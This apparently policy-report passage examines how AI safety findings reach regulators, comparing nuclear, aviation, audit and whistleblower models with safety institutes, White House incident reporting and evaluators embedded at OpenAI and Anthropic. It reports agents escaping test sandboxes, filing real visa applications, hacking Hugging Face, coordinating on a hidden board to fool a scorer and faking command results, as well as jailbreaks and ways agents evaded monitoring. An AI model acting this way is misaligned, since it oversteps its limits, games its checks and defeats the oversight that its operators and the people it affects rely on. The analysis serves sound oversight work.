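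The Forum could copy INPO's visits without waiting for Congress. INPO's staff interview workers at the plant, so they can find problems that managers have missed or are reluctant to disclose. The Forum's members could agree to let its staff examine their test records and interview their engineers on a regular schedule. Members would have to trust the Forum with far more information than they do now, and the Forum would need standards for judging them. These standards would be harder to write than INPO's because developers replace their models within months, while a reactor runs for decades.

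The size of INPO's own contribution to safety is uncertain. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, attributes two decades of better performance to several causes, including the utilities' own safety culture, INPO and a strong, independent NRC. The credit given to the NRC is more believable because an industry group has little reason to praise its regulator, but nobody can observe how INPO would have done without the NRC.

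E&E News reports that the NRC, at the White House's direction, is cutting back its oversight and plans fewer plant inspections. Ho Nieh of the NRC has defended many of the changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now advises the industry, told E&E News that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO, and called the two bodies complementary. The NRC and INPO still meet every year, partly in closed session, according to the NRC's *2026 Annual Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)/ U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). If the NRC inspects less, more of what it knows about each plant will come from INPO's evaluations, and any rule against acting on them will constrain it more.

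## Government safety institutes and the White House reporting channel

A safety institute is part of a government, so whatever it learns has already reached one, whereas the Frontier Model Forum is not known to pass findings to any government. The UK and the United States each have an institute that tests companies' models, often before release, but neither can order a developer to do anything. In autumn 2026 the White House began building a separate channel for developers to report incidents to federal officials.

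### How the institutes get findings

The UK's AI Security Institute was founded in 2023. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

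Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. A developer gives the institute's staff access to a model, and the staff try to make it do dangerous things, such as break into a network or explain how to make a pathogen. They report their findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. CAISI now shares pre-release testing with the National Security Agency (NSA) under a June 2026 executive order, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. The order left testing voluntary.

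In autumn 2024, for example, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. In a joint report that November, both institutes said they had routinely bypassed the safeguards with jailbreaks. Anthropic had released the model in October, and no regulator had the power to delay the release.

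Testing gives an institute evidence that the developer did not select, whereas consortium members send only what they choose. But testing doesn't show what a model has already done inside the company. An outside test would probably have missed Anthropic's visa applications, which happened during the company's own testing.

Neither institute has a publicly known duty to pass its findings to a regulator. Such a duty would achieve little in the UK at present because the country has no law on the safety of the most advanced AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

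The Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of legal powers to examine models or halt their deployment. It makes recommendations on all ten, but notes that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could still set conditions for selling a model in the UK, but would have more trouble inspecting a training run in California.

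### What institutes may tell each other

Several countries have set up safety institutes, and in 2024 they formed an international network. Members agreed to share research, test results and methods "as appropriate", which left each institute to decide what that meant. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share. These two had much more to share than the others because the leading developers were in their countries.

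Once an institute has established that sharing something would be useful, it asks two questions. Is the information proprietary or otherwise sensitive? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security? The answers sort information into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons from running an institute | Share with the whole network |
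| "Gray area" | Test results after a model's release, detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of risks and capabilities | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, trade secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a close ally |

Suppose the UK institute finds a prompt that gets past a model's filter on pathogen questions a month before the model's release. It could tell the Americans but would keep the result from the rest of the network. After the release, it might share a summary more widely, but it would probably still withhold the exact prompt because it would help anyone trying to misuse the model. The institute could freely share its testing standard with the other institutes, but they might never learn that the model had failed it.

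Most of the findings that matter to a regulator therefore fall into the two more restricted tiers. Thurnherr's reason for this caution is that companies may stop volunteering information if they think an institute is careless with their secrets, and an institute without legal powers cannot make them resume. It may not even know what to ask for. She acknowledges that companies' goodwill would matter less if institutes could compel disclosure.

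The proposal was written before the break-ins of 2026 and treats cyber incidents mainly as a danger to developers, because a detailed report could help someone steal a model. But when a developer's own agent attacks someone else, the victim may be in a country that would not receive the report. Australia belongs to the network, yet it learned about OpenAI's intrusions into its government websites from an email to a general address. If a British or American institute had known earlier, it would have needed a rule for warning the victim's government, which the three tiers do not include.

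### Twenty visa applications and a demand for disclosure

The American reporting channel developed after Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model had filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website. The department said its systems were never compromised, according to Hoefer.

Anthropic disclosed several other unintended actions at the same time, including a false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay much more than a rule requiring immediate disclosure, which could have saved about two weeks at most.

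In October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had recently created, told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. They warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering.

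The warning did not specify the penalty. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out of its test environment, so the Force had no obvious legal means to enforce its demand. The timing may also have discouraged other developers from reporting, because the Force threatened the whole industry soon after Anthropic had itself reported the visa applications to the government. But the threat was aimed at delay and poor repairs, and several companies had taken weeks or months to disclose incidents.

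The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting but asked the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks.

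The Force put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, so it would cover more than escapes by agents. By early December the public had seen no form, deadline or list of recipients for it.

### What counts as a control incident

The day after the Force's meeting, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and CAISSI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. The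 limits may be implicit, and nobody outside the company has to be affected for an event to count.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. The definitions would probably apply to some of the findings discussed so far as follows:

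| Event | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model files real visa applications instead of practice ones | Control incident | Nobody told it to leave the practice environment |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Control incident, and also a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face | The agents left their test and attacked another company |
| Claude hacks real organizations after hearing that they are simulated | Arguable | Its operator asked for hacking, but not of real targets |
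| Staff notice before a test that the sandbox is connected to the internet | Near miss | An escape was foreseeable |
| A user finds a wording that defeats the pathogen filter | Neither | A person directed the model |
| A test shows that a model can explain how to make a pathogen | Neither | The model did what the testers asked |

The agencies' definition counts the visa applications as an incident because the model crossed a boundary, even though no official processed them. A definition based on harm would count them only as a near miss. The agencies' definition is much broader than the one in California's law, which state officials thought did not cover even the Hugging Face breach. But the agencies left severity scores for future work, so companies still have to decide for themselves which uninstructed actions are significant.

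The last two rows show what the practices leave out. Michael's system is supposed to cover jailbreaks, and CAISSI's own tests can reveal a dangerous capability. If all three worked as planned, the government could learn of most kinds of finding, but it would need companies to cooperate on every one.

Under the practices, companies should also produce better evidence by preserving records of what an agent did and keeping logs that no one can secretly alter. After an incident, they should find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. They should then coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices provide channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

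Other recommendations address the weak monitoring that caused the delay in Philadelphia. The president of the evaluator METR told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models in test environments, because there was too much data for people to read. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies caution against relying on AI alone. They also want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

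The October practices therefore asked companies to record the kind of detail that Hoefer warns could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, while those companies still faced the threat of punishment.

### The offer of relief in November

On November 12 the Force took a softer line at a closed White House meeting. An official who spoke anonymously said that it had recommended that federal agencies relax enforcement over cybersecurity incidents to encourage AI companies to report major ones. The official's account, as 金融界 gives it, contains three main points:

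- The agencies' existing standards for opening enforcement cases over cyber incidents may be outdated.
- Those standards may discourage companies from sharing important information.
- For the next 12 months or longer, agencies should limit how far they hold companies liable.

In the administration's public statement, by contrast, a spokesperson said that officials had discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and power companies, could describe vulnerabilities and attacks without fearing legal consequences. Reuters' account of the statement, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), reports that Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, but the legal relief was for the infrastructure providers.

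Both accounts may be accurate, since looser standards for cyber cases could help a hacked bank as well as the developer whose agent hacked it. But only the anonymous account extends the relief to developers. The White House does not appear to have published the recommendation, so its exact conditions are unknown. A company deciding whether to report an incident would need to know:

- which agencies have agreed to limit enforcement, and for which violations;
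- how soon it has to report;
- whether it still qualifies if its agent harmed someone;
- whether an agency may use the report as a lead and then prove the same facts from other evidence.

NASA's aviation reporting system provides written answers to comparable questions, so pilots know before they report how they will be treated. The Force's recommendation resembles the trial safe harbors GovAI proposed in September, but a safe harbor is of little use if companies cannot read its terms.

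Even a clear promise of leniency from federal agencies would not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or European officials. California sued OpenAI four days after the November meeting. At the federal level, the most important decision belongs to the Federal Trade Commission, which had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Ferguson, its chair, attended the meeting, but the Commission has not publicly promised to be more lenient with companies that report.

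The threats and the leniency that followed about a month later could work together, as mandatory reporting and protection for those who reported did in Danish aviation. But Denmark put both into law. The American approach so far consists of a demand with no statute behind it and a recommendation that agencies can ignore.

### Testing by permission

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test has a reason not to offend that developer. Thurnherr's framework turns this concern into a rule by counting the loss of companies' trust as a reason against sharing. An institute that applied the rule strictly could share the most damaging results only with the developer.

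The 2024 joint report is some evidence against this. Both institutes said publicly that they could get around Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic kept working with them. But jailbreaks worked on most models at the time, so the result did not make Anthropic look much worse than its rivals. A harder test would come if an institute considered a model too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That could mean that it finds outside testing useful, or that it does not see the testers as much of a threat.

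Giving institutes a legal right of access would make them less dependent on developers' goodwill, but it might also make developers less candid. A company's engineers can provide a model without mentioning its oddities, and testers cannot demand records of a problem they don't know about. Still, drug makers send the FDA many reports under a legal duty, which shows that compulsion can coexist with a steady flow of information, at least when the law specifies what to report.

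Another option is to keep the institute friendly and give the power to punish to a separate body. In nuclear power, INPO conducts discreet reviews and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces the rules. The EU has something closer to this for AI. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI notified the European AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The UK institute has no such regulator behind it, so any leniency would do more harm.

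### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

CAISI's independence came into question on October 12, 2026, when The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds, citing a senior Commerce Department official, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center.

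An Associated Press story of November 8, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gave a similar account. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the White House might politicize the center's decisions and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

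The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned the report from his science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership in the technology. The statement did not deny the new arrangement or explain what would protect the center's findings from interference.

The center was already in a weak position. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August Congress began asking why. The publications therefore stopped before the reported move to the White House, so the move alone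 cannot explain why they stopped.

Critics fear that officials will bury findings to protect companies, but developers may worry that what they tell a testing center will reach someone who can punish them. Ferguson helps lead the Force while his agency investigates OpenAI and Anthropic. No public evidence shows that he has seen anything developers told CAISSI in confidence. But the staff's reporting line is informal, so companies have no written rule on who may read their information. Both developers and the public could come to trust the center less.

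Intelligence and defense officials also have prominent roles. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Michael works for the Pentagon, and the NSA helps test models before release. These officials and agencies have the expertise to understand a report about a model's hacking ability and the secure systems to protect it. They might also want to use that ability themselves, a temptation governments already face with the software vulnerabilities they collect.

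Supporters of closer ties reply that the center could gain prominence and perhaps money. A tiny office that discovers a serious danger needs someone senior to listen, and the White House can bring several agencies together within hours. The center was never fully separate from the president, since he appoints the secretary of its department. NASA is also part of the executive branch, and pilots have trusted it with reports of their mistakes for 50 years.

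NASA's example shows that an intermediary can work inside the executive branch if it is separate from the enforcers and has firm confidentiality rules. The loss of separation from the Federal Trade Commission and the lack of written rules are therefore more serious problems than the location in the White House. Congress could address both problems by giving CAISSI a statutory charter that guarantees its right to publish and specifies which findings it must pass on, and to whom.

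### A reporting hub at NIST

NIST is a plausible American host for incident reports because it has technical staff, works closely with industry and does not fine companies. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gives NIST, including its AI center, a mandate to help build AI into the standards and procedures for responding to incidents (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, NIST workshop presentation, May 2026).

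The workshop drew more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of AI developers, deployers and users among areas for future work. NIST had therefore not yet committed to running a permanent hub, although the October practices already made it one of three agencies that could receive reports.

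Reporting to several agencies can make shared faults harder to spot. A developer whose agent escaped in January 2027 might notify NIST, the NSA, CISA and whatever office Michael sets up, as well as meeting any state or European reporting duty. If each federal body received a slightly different account, they might all miss that three companies had reported the same fault. A single hub could compare the reports and send each one to the agencies that needed it.

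The hub would need far more capacity than CAISSI has. According to Johnson, researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred in the summer of 2026. Near misses would add to the total. NASA has specialist analysts to read its aviation reports, whereas CAISSI's small budget already has to cover testing and all its other work.

A hub at NIST would also need a rule on when to disclose a developer's name. NIST cannot fine companies, but that would reassure a developer only if the agency could keep the company's name from the Federal Trade Commission, at least for near misses. For break-ins and other serious incidents, requiring NIST to pass on the name would let a regulator investigate. NASA similarly passes on names in reports of accidents and crimes.

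## Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories

Safety institutes usually see a model around the time of its release, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the model an internal research prototype. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the breach, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It hoped to do this work itself, but its point about timing holds whether or not it does.

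An evaluator working inside a company learns things that no regulator knows. Its agreement with the company mostly determines whether it can share them with regulators.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyze what its agents had done, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported the results on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own account the same day. The three investigators had not seen that account and did not check it.

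OpenAI initially gave the outside evaluators two days on its premises. It invited them back in early August, after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and again in mid-August, after they pointed out gaps. By the end they had spent six days there and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a hidden message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning.

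Three people could not read all this, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyze it, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. METR's policy lets it accept such credits but not payment. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* noticed that the main model doing the analysis had also played a minor part in the attack. They quoted a footnote in which the investigators admit that one AI-written summary did not mention that an agent's behavior was plainly malicious.

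OpenAI had revealed the message board at a security conference on August 5, so the investigators mainly added detail about what the agents did there and why. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. They also found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The usual explanation had been that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, but they had already worked out how to produce those.

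They found that agents had faked some of the recorded results of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says the fakes were easily noticed tests and that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The breach fits the deception category in California's SB 53 less well if the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. A regulator told only that logs had been falsified could not have learned this.

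The agreement excluded much of what a regulator would want to know:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had penetrated the systems they attacked;
- similar behavior during training, which began in May;
- the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13;
- the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model too.

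OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report. The private version quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. They say that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

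Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report could deter developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. That concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. One LessWrong commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could refuse access next time.

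That criticism is fair, but OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators found gaps. It might have been less forthcoming if the investigators had been required to send everything to California's Attorney General. There is no public evidence that any regulator received more of their findings than the public did.

METR later examined one of the excluded subjects, OpenAI's monitoring. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of tests in which METR found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The problem seems to have been fixed without a regulator, but only because OpenAI agreed to the tests and chose to act.

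### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication, as Boero also emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

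A project that METR had started at Anthropic in August shows how much redactions can matter. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff on it for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

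METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of that report, the company considered it plausible that the speedup had exceeded two, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The confidential version's central estimate was still slightly below two, so the public statement was not false, but it sounded more certain than the company was, which an outsider who had read only the public version could not have known.

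METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from using the information to move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

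The House of Commons committee that had criticized Britain's reliance on voluntary cooperation asked about the redactions, but Anthropic refused to give it the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote on December 4 that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee therefore has to trust METR's judgment, which METR cannot justify to it without the redacted material.

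METR had reported no important undisclosed redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The later project covered an unusually sensitive subject, so the two cases do not establish a trend. But deeper access will tend to give evaluators more evidence that they cannot publish, which would make a secure route to a regulator more useful.

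### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations with narrower terms. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models and the company's safety practices | "Employee-like" access for six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
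| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | Six staff for four months; free discussion only with approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Publishes some lessons as it goes |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring is planned | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
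| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves staff and requests for more access | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these conditions publicly an essential part of its agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another term, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

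Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, so these limits could leave some problems undiscovered.

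Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for its embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce does not have employee-like access. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, a serious restriction because such a model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly.

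That gives someone other than managers the full evidence, but the committee is still part of the organization under review. None of the public terms at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to require evaluators to tell a regulator anything. The terms also do not clearly permit evaluators to send a regulator what the company has redacted, so an evaluator would probably need the company's consent.

One indirect route is METR's technical assistance to the European AI Office, the regulator investigating OpenAI over the breach. METR could use its experience to help officials ask better questions without revealing anything confidential, though no public evidence shows whether it has done so in this case.

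### The White House deadline and the bank examiner

The companies that signed the White House Accord in September promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

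The Accord is voluntary, and there is no public sign that the auditors will have to tell the government what they find. OpenAI already says its agreements with the four assessors fulfill its commitments under the Accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible. A company could therefore meet the deadline without giving officials any more information.

When he announced Anthropic's program, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. A bank examiner works for the regulator and has a legal right to see the bank's records. The bank cannot choose its examiners, edit their reports or remove them. If they find a serious weakness, their agency can order the bank to fix it. An AI evaluator has none of these powers, and all its access depends on the company's consent.

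Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses payment, which makes it more independent than an accounting firm in one respect, but it is hard to replace because few people outside the companies have the necessary skills.

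Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so the regulator sees the evidence but the public sees almost nothing. METR publishes its conclusions, though regulators don't necessarily see the evidence behind them. Even when bank examiners find a problem, it may not be corrected in time. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

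### The company auditor's duty to report

Company auditors are a closer model, since they are private firms that their clients hire. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, the auditor of a US public company must sometimes make sure that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) learns of a client's illegal conduct. Suppose an auditor finds payments that look like bribes:

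1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard opinion as a result.
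4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its report to the SEC. It may resign as well, but resigning does not remove the duty to report.

If the board received the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC would hear from the company by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. The law protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports, and the SEC can fine those who willfully fail to make them.

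Auditors rarely reach the last steps. GAO counted only 29 reports to the SEC under Section 10A between 1996 and May 2003, a period that included the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The number may be low because the duty works and companies fix problems to avoid being reported, or because auditors avoid reaching conclusions that would oblige them to report a paying client. The count is old and doesn't show which explanation is right.

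OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce already resembles the early steps of Section 10A, because a board committee receives the full findings. Suppose Transluce found that an internal-only model was sabotaging OpenAI's safety tests, and the committee did nothing. Transluce could not publish the result. It could say that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, but a regulator would not know from that what to ask about. Under a rule like Section 10A, the regulator would learn of the problem within two business days of Transluce's final report to the board.

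Lawmakers would have to change the trigger for reporting, because Section 10A concerns illegal acts that affect a company's accounts, and a developer may break no law by running a dangerous model internally. A rule for AI could instead list serious findings, such as a model escaping its controls, and apply when the developer fails to fix the problem by a set date. This would preserve some candor, because engineers would know that the company would have a chance to fix most problems before an evaluator reported them.

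The duty would also work only if developers were required to have evaluators. A public company cannot avoid Section 10A by declining to have an auditor, because it needs an audit to meet its legal obligations. An AI developer can refuse to renew an evaluator's access, and METR's investigators worried about discouraging future invitations even though they had no duty to report to anyone. If Congress imposed the duty without requiring evaluation, developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to keep evaluators out.

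## Ombudsmen and whistleblower channels

Evaluators inside a laboratory depend on its employees to tell them where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had dealt with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

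OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers fear that their former colleagues will now say less. When a company doesn't report a finding, its employees may be the only people aware of it, and they need to know whom they can safely tell.

### What an ombudsman can do

An organizational ombudsman serves the people of a single company, university or agency. The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) lists the profession's four principles:

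- Independence: the ombudsman reports to the top of the organization and holds no other post that could compromise the work.
- Impartiality: the ombudsman takes neither the employee's side nor management's.
- Confidentiality: the ombudsman does not reveal who came or what they said, except where there is an imminent risk of serious harm.
- Informality: the ombudsman does not conduct formal investigations or decide who is right.

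An older version of the International Ombudsman Association's *Standards of Practice* requires ombudsmen to keep no identifying records for the organization and to routinely destroy their notes. It also specifies that what people tell an ombudsman is "not notice to the organization."

If an engineer tells an ombudsman that a model has been getting out of its sandbox, the ombudsman can explain the engineer's options, raise a general concern with managers, or suggest an office that accepts formal complaints. But the company has not formally received a report. This matters when a legal deadline runs from the day the company discovers an incident, as California's does. The company could argue that it had not discovered the incident, though a court might count the engineer's discovery as the company's.

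An ombudsman therefore protects employees well but gives regulators almost no information. The exception for imminent harm could cover a model that helps people make pathogens, but an ombudsman without technical training would struggle to judge how imminent the harm was. None of the AI laws discussed below requires developers to have an ombudsman.

Public ombudsmen investigate complaints about public bodies. The European Ombudsman, for example, handles complaints about EU institutions and can inspect their files, but cannot give them orders. It could examine whether the European AI Office had mishandled a report about OpenAI, but not OpenAI's own conduct. A whistleblower office, by contrast, is part of a regulator or sends reports to one, so an employee's account can start a case against a company.

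### The right-to-warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were legal. The signers asked companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise. That organization would be an intermediary in the sense used here.

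One of the signers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Legislators have since taken up the signers' complaints, with different results in California, Brussels and Washington:

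| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In operation | Proposed |
| Who can report | Safety staff on catastrophic risks; any employee on violations of law | People with a professional connection to an AI provider or deployer | Current and former employees; a later version adds contractors |
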